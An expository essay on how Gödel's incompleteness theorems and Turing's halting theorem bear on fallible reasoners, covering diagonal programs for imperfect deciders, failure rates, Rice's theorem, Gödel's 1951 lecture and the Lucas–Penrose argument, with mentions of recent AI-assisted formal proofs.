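# How Gödel's and Turing's limits differ from limits on fallible agents that reason about programs

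## Programs, halting and formal proofs

Gödel's incompleteness theorems (1931) and Turing's halting theorem (1936) are the best-known mathematical limits on reasoning. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent formal system with computable rules and enough arithmetic can neither prove nor refute some statements about whole numbers. Alan Turing showed that no program can tell correctly, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Philosophers and computer scientists have often tried to apply these results to human minds and artificial intelligence. But people and AI systems make mistakes, while the theorems, as usually stated, concern reasoners that never err and that work by rules a computer could follow.

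A smaller group of results drops one or both of those conditions. The main one is the Comprehensibility Theorem, which Arthur Charlesworth, a computer scientist at the University of Richmond, published in 2006. Charlesworth (2014), in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, explained it for readers without training in logic. Both the older and the newer results bear on what an agent, human or artificial, can deduce about a program whose text it can read.

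### Turing machines and codes

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a program. Turing started with a person doing arithmetic on squared paper and simplified this to a tape of squares, a finite set of symbols and a finite table of instructions. At each step the machine reads one square, and the table determines what to write there, which way to move and what state to enter next. The machine has unlimited memory and time. Turing machines can produce the same outputs from the same inputs as any software now known, since any string of bits can represent a number.

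A program halts on an input if it stops after finitely many steps, even if that takes longer than the age of the universe. Otherwise it runs forever. The halting problem is the problem of determining whether a given program halts on a given input.

Programs and mathematical statements are both finite texts, so numbers can represent them. One old method gives each symbol a number, say 1 for "0" and 3 for "=", and uses those numbers as exponents on the successive primes 2, 3, 5 and so on. The statement 0 = 0 becomes 2¹ × 3³ × 5¹, which is 270. Factoring 270 recovers the statement. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of a logic textbook, says that the details of the scheme do not matter as long as the coding is effective, meaning that a program could carry it out.

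Coding lets a program take the text of another program, or even its own, as input. It also turns questions into numbers, so Charlesworth can define an agent simply as any function from some natural numbers (coded questions) to natural numbers (coded answers). The answers need not be correct, and the function need not be computable.

### Conjectures as searches that never halt

Halting looks like a technical matter for programmers, but a good deal of mathematics is about it. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Here is a program that looks for a counterexample:

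```
limit = 3
repeat forever:
    for all a, b, c from 1 to limit and all n from 3 to limit:
        if a^n + b^n = c^n: halt
    limit = limit + 1
```

The program needs the rising limit because, if it fixed a, b and n and let c increase without bound, it would never reach the second choice of a. With the limit, it eventually reaches every combination, so it halts if a counterexample exists and runs forever if none does. Fermat's Last Theorem is therefore equivalent to the claim that this program never halts.

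Pierre de Fermat asserted in 1637 that there are no such numbers, so he was right about the program. He published no proof, and Andrew Wiles published one only in 1995. Charlesworth uses the two men to distinguish giving a correct answer from correctly deducing it. His theorem depends on this distinction.

Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has the same form. A program can test the even numbers in turn and halt at the first failure, but nobody knows whether it would ever halt. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, still treated the conjecture as open in December 2026.

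Older papers also list the Riemann hypothesis as an open problem. It limits how far the number of primes up to x can stray from a standard estimate, the logarithmic integral li(x). In one exact version, the gap is less than √x · ln x / (8π) for every whole number x from 2,657 upwards. According to plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, there are 78,498 primes up to 1,000,000, the estimate is off by 130, and the permitted error is 550. A program can check each x in turn and halt at the first one that exceeds the limit. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)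 certified the statement and the proof as correct, which means the program never halts.

Running such a program for a long time would not have settled the matter. Up to 10¹⁹, the estimate li(x) never falls below the true count of primes, so a program looking for the first exception would pass all those numbers without stopping. As plusbeauxjours also notes, mathematicians have proved that an exception exists near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶, if not earlier, so the program does eventually halt, although nobody will ever see it happen.

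The twin prime conjecture is harder to treat this way. It is the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes, such as 11 and 13, differ by exactly 2. A counterexample would be a last pair, and no finite check can establish that a pair is the last, because it would have to cover all larger numbers. One can write a program that takes a number N, looks for a twin pair beyond N and halts on finding one. The conjecture is then that this program halts for every N, which is a claim about infinitely many runs, whereas Fermat's theorem concerned a single run that never halts.

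The twin prime conjecture was still open in September 2026, when the statistician Weijie Su of OpenAI told a Chinese science newspaper that a solution was very distant (韩, 2026, *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*). Su had just used AI to show that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart.

### What a formal proof is

Watching a search cannot show that it will run forever, so we need a proof to know that it will. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal system for statements about the natural numbers. Its language has symbols for zero, successor (s0 is one, ss0 is two), addition, multiplication, equality and order, as well as logical symbols such as ¬ for "not", → for "if … then" and ∀ for "for every". Some sentences are axioms, and rules of inference let us derive new sentences from old ones. For example, modus ponens lets us derive B from A and A → B.

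A formal proof is a finite list of sentences in which each is an axiom or follows by a rule from earlier ones. The last sentence on the list is a theorem. Here is a proof that 1 + 0 = 1:

1. ∀x(x + 0 = x), an axiom of PA
2. ∀x(x + 0 = x) → (s0 + 0 = s0), an axiom of logic
3. s0 + 0 = s0, from lines 1 and 2 by modus ponens

In a formal proof, only the shape of the sentences counts, so a checker need not know what the plus sign means. Alpöge's proof, in a logic far stronger than PA, is an extreme case. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that all 175,187 of its modules had compiled without error and that its main theorems rest on three standard axioms. At that time, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, nobody understood the many steps of the argument.

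Because numbers can code programs, PA has a sentence H(P) for each program P that is true exactly when P halts on a fixed input. If P halts, PA proves H(P), since the run is finite and a proof can follow it step by step. If P never halts, there is no finite run to follow, so a proof of ¬H(P) needs a general argument, which can be hard to find. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem implies that a program searching for a counterexample to it never halts, and the theorem took about 350 years to prove. For some programs that never halt, PA has no proof of ¬H(P), which is one form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

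The theorems of PA form a computably enumerable set, meaning that some program can list them. The program generates every finite list of sentences, checks each list against the rules, and prints the last sentence of each list that passes. A small change turns it into a proof search that takes the code of a sentence as input and halts if and only if it finds a proof of that sentence. The search cannot report that there is no proof. If it has run for a billion steps without finding one, the proof may not exist, or it may be longer than anything tried so far.

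Proof search is also a second way to turn a conjecture into a halting problem, and unlike the first, it covers the twin prime conjecture. Most mathematicians assume that every provable mathematical statement has a formal proof in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a system much stronger than PA. Charlesworth calls this assumption Hilbert's Thesis and points out that, under it, the twin prime conjecture can be rigorously proved if and only if a search through the proofs of ZF for a proof of it halts. This search tests whether the conjecture is provable, rather than whether it is true. If Fermat's program never halts, Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but if the search for a proof of the twin prime conjecture never halts, the conjecture might be false, or it might be true but unprovable in ZF. The continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, has neither a proof nor a refutation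 in ZF, so a search for either one runs forever.

### Consistency, soundness and explosion

A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. *The Unprovability of Consistency* lists an equivalent condition: there is at least one sentence the system does not prove. The two are equivalent because in ordinary logic a single contradiction proves every sentence, a principle called explosion. Suppose a system proves both A and ¬A, and let B be any sentence. From A, the system can derive "A or B", and from "A or B" together with ¬A, it can derive B. An inconsistent system that includes PA therefore proves, for every program, both that the program halts and that it does not, so the system's theorems carry no information about programs.

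A sound system proves only true statements, which is a stronger property than consistency. Every sound system is consistent, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system can be unsound. For example, if a program P never halts but PA cannot prove this, then adding the false sentence H(P) ("P halts") to PA as an axiom gives a system with a false theorem. That system is still consistent, because PA cannot prove ¬H(P).

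For the searches described above, if a consistent system that includes PA proves that a program never halts, then the program never halts. If it did halt, PA would prove that it halts, and the system would contain a contradiction. Consistency does not guarantee that proofs that a program *does* halt are correct, as the false axiom H(P) shows. Charlesworth makes the stronger assumption that PA is sound, and few mathematicians would object.

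### The rules and the player

An agent who reasons in a sound system may still be unreliable, and an agent who contradicts itself need not, by explosion, believe everything, because the agent and the system are different things. Charlesworth compares the system to the rules of chess, which guarantee that no square holds two pieces after a legal move. A player may still try to put two pieces on one square, but that move is illegal and leaves the rules unchanged. Similarly, an agent may offer as a proof in PA a list of sentences that breaks the rules of PA. The list is not a proof, so it does not affect the soundness of PA.

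Explosion is also a property of the formal system, because the system contains everything that its rules yield from its axioms. An agent in Charlesworth's sense is only a function from questions to answers, so a wrong answer to one question does not determine its answers to others. The history of mathematics is consistent with this. Many people accepted the proof of the four colour theorem that Alfred Kempe published in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the flaw only in 1890. Mathematicians did not go on to deduce arbitrary statements, such as 0 = 1, during those eleven years.

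Software that checks proofs can make mistakes too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a spike in 2026 in newly found bugs in proof checkers, including Lean's kernel, the small component that has to approve every proof. A checker with a bug can accept an invalid proof, so the Lean and Mathlib communities ran Alpöge's proof through several independent checkers. Two of these come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

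Even when a proof checker is perfect, a reader can misread the statement it has checked. Karazoupis wrote a sentence in Lean that looks like Goldbach's conjecture but replaces an exact equation with a subtraction that gives zero whenever the true result would be negative. The pair 3 and 3 then passes as a solution for every even number from 6 up, including 20. Six checkers correctly accepted the proof of this sentence, which is true but is not Goldbach's conjecture.

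The classical limits rest on two assumptions about the reasoner. The first is that it never errs. Turing's theorem concerns a machine that is supposed to answer every halting question correctly, and Gödel's concerns a system with no contradictions. The second is that the reasoner is computable, meaning that some Turing machine could do the same work.

An agent can be fallible without being computable, or computable without being fallible. A program that answers "halts" to every question is computable and wrong about infinitely many programs. A program that runs whatever program it receives, and answers "halts" only once the run has stopped, is computable and never wrong, though it gives no answer for programs that run forever. The function that gives the right answer for every program is also never wrong, but by Turing's theorem no machine computes it. Changing one of its answers produces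 a function that is both fallible and uncomputable. Uncomputable functions vastly outnumber computable ones, because there are only countably many Turing machines (one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on) and uncountably many functions from natural numbers to natural numbers. Whether human mathematicians are computable is disputed, but they are certainly fallible, and Charlesworth's definition of an agent covers them either way.

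## Turing's halting theorem and what it says about unreliable programs

No program answers every halting question correctly. To prove this, suppose that some decider P does. Whatever program and input it receives, P eventually stops with the right answer, "halts" or "does not halt". We can then write another program that uses P as a subroutine:

```
opposite(x):
    run P on the question "does program x halt on input x?"
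    if the answer is "halts": loop forever
    if the answer is "does not halt": halt
```

The input x can be the text of any program, including `opposite` itself. If P answers that `opposite` halts on its own text, `opposite` loops forever. If P answers that `opposite` does not halt, `opposite` halts. P is wrong either way, which contradicts the assumption, so no such P exists.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. It uses an infinite table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text, where each cell records whether the row's program halts on the column's text. The diagonal cells record whether each program halts on its own text. `opposite` does the reverse on that text, so it differs from every row. But `opposite` is itself a program and must have a row, which is a contradiction. Georg Cantor invented the method to show that no list contains all the real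 numbers, and in his proof the contradiction rules out the list. A list of all programs does exist, as *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) points out, so here the contradiction rules out the decider.

Turing never published this argument. Hamkins and Nenu (2024) report in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* that the word "halt" does not occur in his 1936 paper, where the machines are designed to run forever, printing the digits of a number. Turing proved that no program can tell in general whether a machine will ever print a given symbol. This is almost the halting problem, since any program can be made to print a special mark just before it halts. He also proved that no program can tell in general whether a machine will print infinitely many digits, which is a strictly harder question. For example, a program that prints a digit for each pair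 of twin primes it finds will print infinitely many digits if and only if the twin prime conjecture is true. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to credit Turing, with that qualification.

### A diagonal program for every decider

The proof makes little use of the assumption that P is perfect. If we drop it and let P be any decider at all, `opposite` is still a program, and we can still ask what it does with its own text. Charlesworth states the answer as a lemma, numbered 7.15 in the 2006 paper. From any decider P, one can compute a diagonal program P′ such that:

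- (a) if P answers that P′ halts, then P′ does not halt;
- (b) if P answers that P′ does not halt, then P′ halts;
- (c) if P never answers the question about P′, then P′ does not halt.

Here "P′ halts" is short for "P′ halts when its input is its own code, with a tag marking this as a halting question".

To prove this, let P′ be the program `opposite` with the text of P pasted in. When P′ receives its own code, it runs P on the question of whether P′ halts, then does the opposite of the answer, which gives (a) and (b). In (c), P never returns an answer, so P′ never halts. A single program can construct P′ from any P, without running P or checking whether P is any good.

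Some deciders stop and print "I don't know". Charlesworth's construction first rewrites them to loop forever, so that (c) applies. Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, instead leaves them unchanged and chooses what the diagonal program does when it reads "I don't know". If the diagonal program halts, the decider fails on a program that halts, and if it loops, the decider fails on a program that runs forever. A decider that is never wrong but sometimes gives up therefore fails on programs of both kinds.

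The lemma describes a particular program about which P gives a wrong answer, in cases (a) and (b), or no answer, in case (c), whereas the textbook proof ends in a contradiction. Charlesworth stresses that the lemma does not require even 1% of P's answers to be correct.

### Four deciders and their diagonal programs

A decider that answers "halts" to every question is wrong about every program that runs forever, including its own P′, which receives that answer and goes into the loop. A decider that always answers "does not halt" is also wrong about its P′, which stops almost at once after receiving that answer.

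A decider that never answers gives no wrong answers. The P′ built from it runs the decider and therefore never halts. Anyone who reads the two programs can see that "does not halt" is the correct answer about P′, but the decider does not give it.

The fourth decider simulates the program for 1,000 steps and answers "halts" if the program stops in that time. Otherwise it guesses "does not halt". Its "halts" answers are always correct, so it is wrong only about programs that halt after more than 1,000 steps.

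Its P′ begins by running a copy of this decider on P′, so P′ simulates itself. P′ cannot stop within 1,000 steps, because it stops only after its copy of the decider answers "does not halt", and the copy gives that answer only after simulating 1,000 steps, which takes at least 1,000 steps. Since P′ is still running at step 1,000, the decider answers "does not halt", and P′ then stops. If the limit were a billion steps, P′ would run longer before stopping, but the decider would still be wrong.

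The limit can also grow with the program. Valmari describes a decider that simulates a program and input of total length n for 9^(9ⁿ) steps, which is already about 2 × 10⁷⁷ for n = 2. It outputs "halts" if the program stops, "does not halt" if the program returns to an earlier configuration, and "I don't know" otherwise. The decider is never wrong, because a program that returns to an earlier configuration repeats forever, but by the lemma it still outputs "I don't know" for some programs. Hamkins and Nenu note that repeating loops are the easy cases of running forever. The hard cases are programs that never repeat a configuration, such as a search through larger and larger numbers.

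For each length N, there is some time by which every N-bit program that will ever halt has halted. A decider could run an N-bit program for that long and, if it was still running, safely answer "does not halt". But *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* explains that no program can compute this time from N, because such a program could be used to solve the halting problem.

### Fallible deciders and the need for a program text

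Charlesworth describes Turing's result as "a limitation on a Turing machine that is assumed to be infallible", and lists this as one way it differs from the Comprehensibility Theorem. The description fits the textbook proof, which starts by assuming a perfect decider, but I would not apply it to Turing's theorem itself.

"No decider is right about every program" is logically equivalent to "every decider is wrong or silent about some program", and the second statement covers fallible deciders. Charlesworth's own lemma shows this, since it covers the decider that always answers "halts", which is wrong about every program that never halts.

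Turing did not confine the limit to infallible machines. He wrote in 1950 that each machine has a critical question to which any definite answer it gives must be wrong, but he thought people should not feel superior, since they often give wrong answers too. He had gone further in 1947, in a remark quoted by Charlesworth, "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent".

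Charlesworth's complaint applies more strongly to what people have tried to infer from the theorem. It is unsurprising that a fallible program fails somewhere, and the failure does not show that a person or another program would do better on the same question. Showing this requires an agent who is right about P′, and arguments of this kind have usually just assumed that the agent is right. The Comprehensibility Theorem replaces that assumption with a condition on what the agent can prove about P.

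The proof needs P to be computable because P′ contains the text of P. The diagonal argument does not apply to the function that answers every halting question correctly, because no program can contain that function. It also does not apply to a human mathematician, unless some program could do the mathematician's work.

A commenter on *computability and complexity*, a LessWrong post, objects that a decider could detect a program that contains it and act accordingly. Even if the decider P detects P′, the program containing it, P must still answer "halts", answer "does not halt" or give no answer. The copy of P inside P′ has the same text and receives the same question, so it does the same as the original. At most, detection can make P give no answer where it would have given a wrong one.

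We can repair P by adding a line that gives the right answer about P′, but the repaired decider fails on its own diagonal program, which also contains the added line. Valmari repeats this repair endlessly to show that every decider fails on infinitely many programs. Yet no single program defeats every decider, because for any given program, either the decider that always answers "halts" or the one that always answers "does not halt" is right.

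Repairs make a decider longer, and Valmari, adapting an earlier proof, shows that this is unavoidable. If a decider is never wrong and returns "I don't know" only for programs longer than n characters, we can write a program that goes through all texts in order of length, applies the decider to each, runs to the end every one that the decider reports will halt, and stops at the first "I don't know". By the halting theorem, the decider eventually returns "I don't know", so this program halts. Before it does, it has run every halting program of up to n characters. It cannot have run itself, because a finite run cannot contain a complete simulation of itself plus other steps, so it must be longer than n characters. The rest of the program has a fixed length, so the decider has at least n − e characters, where the constant e depends only on the programming language.

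In some versions of the halting problem, programs have no input, so P′ has to produce its own text instead of receiving it. Kleene's second recursion theorem shows that this is possible. One method is to store the text of the rest of the program in a string inside it. The program writes out that string twice, once as instructions and once in quotation marks as the stored string, to get its complete text. It can then run its copy of the decider on this text and do the opposite of the answer, as before.

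### How often a decider must fail

Infinitely many failures might not matter much if almost all programs were easy. Whether they are depends on how one codes programs.

In *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013) give a procedure that decides halting for almost all Turing machines whose tape has a left end, a result that dates from 2006. The procedure simulates a machine with n states until it halts, runs off the end of the tape or returns to an earlier state, which takes at most n steps. As n grows, the share of machines that halt or run off the tape before returning to an earlier state tends to 100%.

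For almost every Turing machine, "does not halt" is the right answer because the head runs off the end of the tape, which Hamkins and Miasnikov count as not halting. The head runs off because it moves at random, which has little to do with computation. In a machine with very many states, nearly every early step leads to a new state, whose instruction is as likely to move the head left as right, and a random walk on a tape with one end eventually runs off that end with probability 1. If Hamkins and Miasnikov had counted such a run as halting, "halts" would be the right answer for almost every machine.

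The argument fails for machines whose tape is infinite in both directions, and for these Hamkins and Miasnikov could guarantee only a smaller share of easy cases. A machine never halts if none of its instructions leads to the halt state. The share of such machines is (n/(n + 1))²ⁿ, which tends to 1/e², or about 13.5%. It was still an open question whether a decider could settle almost all two-way machines when Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen took up the subject in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (2015).

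Nancy Lynch showed in 1974 that a halting decider's failure rate can be almost anything, depending on how programs are numbered. With one numbering, every decider that is never wrong has a failure rate that tends to 100%, while with another, some such decider has a failure rate that tends to zero. Valmari illustrates the second case with an invented language, SpaciousC++, in which a program halts immediately unless the first half of its text consists of spaces. If it does, the program runs as ordinary C++. The language can express everything that C++ can, but almost all its programs halt immediately, and a decider can identify those by counting spaces.

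Lynch also studied codings that do not waste space in this way, where any program from another coding has an equivalent whose number is larger by at most a constant factor. With such a coding, every decider that is never wrong fails to settle at least a fixed positive share of programs, once one considers enough of them.

The diagonal program P′ helps explain how a halting decider P can fail on a fixed share of programs. Let Q be any program that halts on exactly the same inputs as P′. If P answers that Q halts on its own text, then P′ loops on that text, and so does Q, so P is wrong. The opposite answer is wrong for the same reason. P therefore fails on every such Q, and in some languages these programs make up at least a fixed share of all programs of each large size. One such language is BF, a toy language with eight commands, for which Köhler, Schindelhauer and Ziegler proved that every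 decider errs on at least a constant share of cases at infinitely many sizes. Valmari could not determine whether C++ has the property.

Bienvenu and colleagues work with "optimal" languages, in which the shortest program for any output is at most a constant number of bits longer than in any other language. They measure a decider's failure rate, counting both wrong answers and silence, among all texts of at most n bits, and prove four things:

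- For each decider, there is a positive rate below which its failures never fall once n is large enough.
- There is a positive rate, the same for all deciders, that every decider's failure rate exceeds at infinitely many lengths.
- However small a positive rate one chooses, some decider gets below it at infinitely many lengths.
- If deciders may be silent but never wrong, the third statement holds for some optimal languages and fails for others.

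The proof of the first statement uses the number of programs of at most n bits that halt. Anyone who knows this number can run all those programs in parallel until that many have stopped, and then knows that the rest never will. From the outputs, one can find a text that no program of at most n bits produces. The number therefore takes about n bits to describe, because a much shorter description would give a short program for that text. Suppose a decider failed on only 2ⁿ⁻ᵈ programs. Counting its "halts" answers would give the number to within about 2ⁿ⁻ᵈ, and a correction of roughly n − d bits would make it exact. For large d, that description is too short. Bienvenu and colleagues show that the first two statements also hold for randomised deciders.

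The proof of the third statement uses a decider with a built-in fraction r, set just below the highest share of halting programs that keeps recurring as n grows. At suitable lengths, the decider runs all the programs in parallel until a share r has halted, then answers "does not halt" for the rest. Few of the rest ever halt, so the failure rate at these lengths is low. The proof shows that a suitable r exists, but gives no way to compute it.

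A method can also be right about almost all programs without identifying which ones it is right about. Calude and Desfontaines prove that in some universal languages almost every program halts, so always answering "halts" is almost always right. They also prove that in these languages no program can both identify which programs belong to a set containing almost all programs and correctly decide whether each program in that set halts.

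The constants in these theorems may be tiny, so the theorems do not rule out a decider that is right about 99.9% of programs in some language. They also do not give the failure rate on programs that people write, because those programs are nothing like random texts, most of which would not compile as C++.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem extends the limit on deciding halting to every property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If at least one program has such a property and at least one lacks it, no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property. Valmari gives the example that no general method can tell whether an odd-looking program is a correct syntax checker for C++.

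To prove the theorem, call the property X and suppose that a program R decides it. Assume that a program that loops on every input lacks X (if it has X, use "lacks X" as the property instead), and let E be a program that has X. To find out whether a program Q halts on an input w, write a new program that runs Q on w, discards the result, and then runs E on its own input. If Q halts on w, the new program behaves exactly like E and so has X. If Q does not halt on w, the new program loops on every input and so lacks X. Running R on the new program would therefore determine whether Q halts on w, which by Turing's theorem no program can do for every Q and w.

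A version of this result also holds for fallible programs. Let R be any program that tries to decide whether programs have some behavioral property X. Let E be a program that has X and N a program that lacks it. We can write a program P that obtains its own text, runs R on it, and then behaves like N if R answers "has X" and like E if R answers "lacks X". If R gives either answer about P, that answer is wrong.

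Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text or running time. A program can check whether another is under 100 lines long, or whether it stops within 1,000 steps on a given input. Deciders can also succeed on a restricted class of programs. *The domino problem is decidable for robust tilesets* (2024) calls a Turing machine robust if, for every input, either the machine halts or a fixed system, such as Peano arithmetic, can prove that it does not. For robust machines, a decider can run the machine and search for such a proof in parallel, and one of the two must succeed. No program can decide in general which machines are robust. On machines that are not, the decider may search forever. If the proof system is sound, the decider never gives a wrong answer, so it can never answer when given its own diagonal program.

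## Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the attempts to apply them to minds

The decider that runs a program while searching for a proof that it never halts can also be used to derive Gödel's first incompleteness theorem from Turing's theorem. In its modern form, Gödel's theorem is that for every consistent formal system S that includes PA and has a computably enumerable set of theorems, there is a statement of arithmetic that S neither proves nor refutes.

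Let D be the decider that, given a program P, runs P and at the same time searches for a proof in S of ¬H(P), the sentence that P never halts. D answers "halts" if P stops and "does not halt" if the search succeeds. The first answer is always right because P has stopped, and the second is always right because a consistent system that includes PA never proves ¬H(P) for a program that halts. If S proved ¬H(P) for every program that never halts, D would answer every halting question correctly, which no program can do. So at least one program runs forever although S cannot prove that it does.

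The diagonal program D′ is an example. Since D is never wrong, it gives no answer about D′, so D′ never halts. The sentence ¬H(D′) is therefore true, but S does not prove it. D′ halts if and only if S proves ¬H(D′), so this sentence is true exactly when S does not prove it. Logicians call such a sentence a Gödel sentence for S.

S cannot refute ¬H(D′) either, provided that S never proves that a program halts when it does not. Gödel needed a similar condition. J. Barkley Rosser later needed only consistency, because he chose a different sentence (Koellner 2018, *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*). Rosser's idea also works with programs. Let R be a program that searches S for a proof of "R prints 1" or of "R does not print 1". If R first finds a proof that it prints 1, it prints 0 and stops. If it first finds a proof that it does not print 1, it prints 1 and stops. Either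 way the run is finite, so PA proves what R printed, which contradicts the proof R found. A consistent S therefore proves neither statement.

### A search for contradictions

Let C be a program that lists the theorems of S and halts if it ever lists both a statement and its negation. S is consistent if and only if C never halts, so the sentence ¬H(C), which logicians write as Con(S), expresses the consistency of S. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if S is consistent, S cannot prove that C never halts. Researchers have written C for Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory as quite a small Turing machine.

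The proof reuses D′. If D′ halts, then D has found a proof of ¬H(D′) in S. S also proves H(D′) in that case, by following the finite run, so S contains a contradiction and C halts. Therefore, if C never halts, neither does D′. This argument can be formalized in PA, so S proves ¬H(C) → ¬H(D′). A consistent S does not prove ¬H(D′), so it does not prove ¬H(C) either.

The laborious part is showing that PA can carry out the argument, in particular the step from "D′ halts" to "S proves that D′ halts". *The Unprovability of Consistency* omits the details of a step like this, which it estimates would take about a dozen pages.

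The second theorem is only about proofs in S itself, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* stresses. A stronger system may well prove that C never halts. For example, second-order arithmetic proves that PA is consistent, and third-order arithmetic proves that second-order arithmetic is consistent, but none of these systems can prove that a search for contradictions in itself never halts. A proof of Con(S) in S would not be reassuring anyway, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency.

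A consistent system can prove that it is inconsistent. Let C be a program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic (PA) and halts if it finds one, and let H(C) be the statement that C halts. PA cannot prove ¬H(C), so adding the false axiom H(C) to PA creates no contradiction. The new system proves that PA is inconsistent, and hence that the new system is too, since it includes all of PA's axioms.

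### Dropping consistency, enumerability or closure

If S is inconsistent, D may answer "does not halt" about programs that halt. By explosion, S then proves every sentence, so no true sentence is unprovable in S.

If no program can list the theorems of S, then D and C do not exist, because neither could search S. For example, no program lists the set of all true statements of arithmetic, which is consistent and settles every halting question. But a system can still be incomplete when no program lists its theorems. *Can Humans Escape Gödel?* (McCullough 1995) adds every true statement of arithmetic to the usual axioms of set theory. No program can list the theorems of the resulting system, but a formula of set theory defines them, which is enough to construct a Gödel sentence. The system also cannot prove its own consistency.

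The proofs also assume that S is closed under deduction, meaning that it contains everything that follows from its theorems. Without closure, consistency guarantees very little. For example, a program can list ¬H(P) for every program P and nothing else. This list never includes both a statement and its negation, and it answers every halting question, but its answer is wrong for every program that halts. In a closed system that includes PA, each wrong answer would produce a contradiction.

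The second theorem also fails without closure. A program can print the axioms of PA and the statement that the program itself never prints both a sentence and its negation. It can refer to itself because, as Kleene showed, a program can obtain its own text. Everything it prints is true, so it correctly asserts its own consistency.

### Gödel's 1951 lecture

In his 1951 Gibbs lecture to the American Mathematical Society, Gödel considered what the theorems imply about the human mind. Koellner reconstructs his argument with three sets of statements. F contains the theorems of some formal system, K contains everything that an idealised human mathematician could prove, and T contains everything true. Gödel assumed that K lies within T, meaning that the idealised mathematician never proves anything false.

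If this mathematician can see with mathematical certainty that the axioms and rules of F are correct, she can also see that F is consistent. F cannot prove this, so K goes beyond F. But K might not go beyond every formal system. Some F might prove exactly what she can prove, although she could never see that F is correct. Con(F) would then be true but not in K, and its negation would not be in K either because it is false, so no human proof could ever settle whether F is consistent.

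Gödel concluded that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or there are absolutely unsolvable problems about whole-number solutions to polynomial equations, or both. He called this disjunction a mathematically established fact. He also believed, but did not claim to have proved, that the mind surpasses every machine and that no problem is absolutely unsolvable.

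Gödel thought that both sides of his disjunction counted against materialism. He argued that if the mind surpasses every machine, it is more than the brain, which seems to be a finite machine made of neurons. He also argued that if there are absolutely unsolvable problems, mathematics is not a human creation, because creators know all the properties of what they create. These inferences are much more debatable than the disjunction itself.

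The logician William Reinhardt gave a version in 1986 that avoids talk of minds. As Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, presents it, Reinhardt's implication is that if K is a set of true arithmetical statements, then at least one of the following holds:

- every computably enumerable set of true arithmetical statements is contained in K and is smaller than K;
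- K leaves out some true arithmetical statement.

To prove this, suppose that K leaves out no true arithmetical statement, and so is the set of all of them. By a theorem usually credited to Alfred Tarski, no program lists all and only the truths of arithmetic, so every computably enumerable set of these truths is a proper subset of K.

The two claims in Reinhardt's implication cannot both hold, although it is stated with an inclusive "or". If K leaves out an arithmetical truth, the set containing only that truth is computably enumerable and is not contained in K. So the claim that K contains every computably enumerable set of arithmetical truths is equivalent to the claim that K contains every arithmetical truth. Gödel's claim that the mind surpasses every machine is weaker, since it requires only that no machine's output equals K.

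The proof works for any set K of true statements, so we can't learn anything about people from it unless someone specifies what K is. It also applies only if everything in K is true. Charlesworth therefore considers it no help with actual human reasoning. For that, he offers his 2016 COAT theorem, which restates Gödel's disjunction for agents that may be wrong.

### Lucas and Penrose

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that Gödel's theorem does show that the mind is not a machine. The physicist Roger Penrose defended a similar argument in a book in 1989. In its shortest form, it runs as follows:

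1. Suppose that a Turing machine could list exactly the mathematical sentences that some mathematician accepts, including the axioms of PA.
2. The logical consequences of those sentences then form a system S with a computably enumerable set of theorems.
3. By Gödel's theorem, S has a Gödel sentence G that is true but that S does not prove.
4. By following Gödel's reasoning, the mathematician can see that G is true, so she accepts G.
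5. G is therefore in S after all, which is a contradiction.

A critic who adds G to the machine gets a larger machine with a new Gödel sentence, to which Lucas could apply the same argument. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Lucas saw the argument as a method for refuting each proposed machine in turn.

The trouble is in steps 3 and 4. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if S is consistent*, and S can prove that conditional as well. To go further than S and conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that S is consistent.

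If H(P) is the statement that a program P halts, then Peano arithmetic (PA) with ¬H(P) as an extra axiom is consistent if and only if P never halts. Anyone who could always tell whether a system was consistent could solve the halting problem, which no machine can do. Koellner points out that an argument assumes its conclusion if it starts by granting mathematicians this ability. His example in 2018 was PA with the Riemann hypothesis as an extra axiom. That system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true, and at the time nobody knew whether it was.

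Lucas replied that one can sometimes prove a system's consistency from outside the system, as Gerhard Gentzen did for arithmetic. He admitted that the outside considerations have to be consistent too, and people cannot step outside their own reasoning to check all of it. He also suggested that we have to assume our own consistency in order to think at all, but needing to assume it would not make us consistent.

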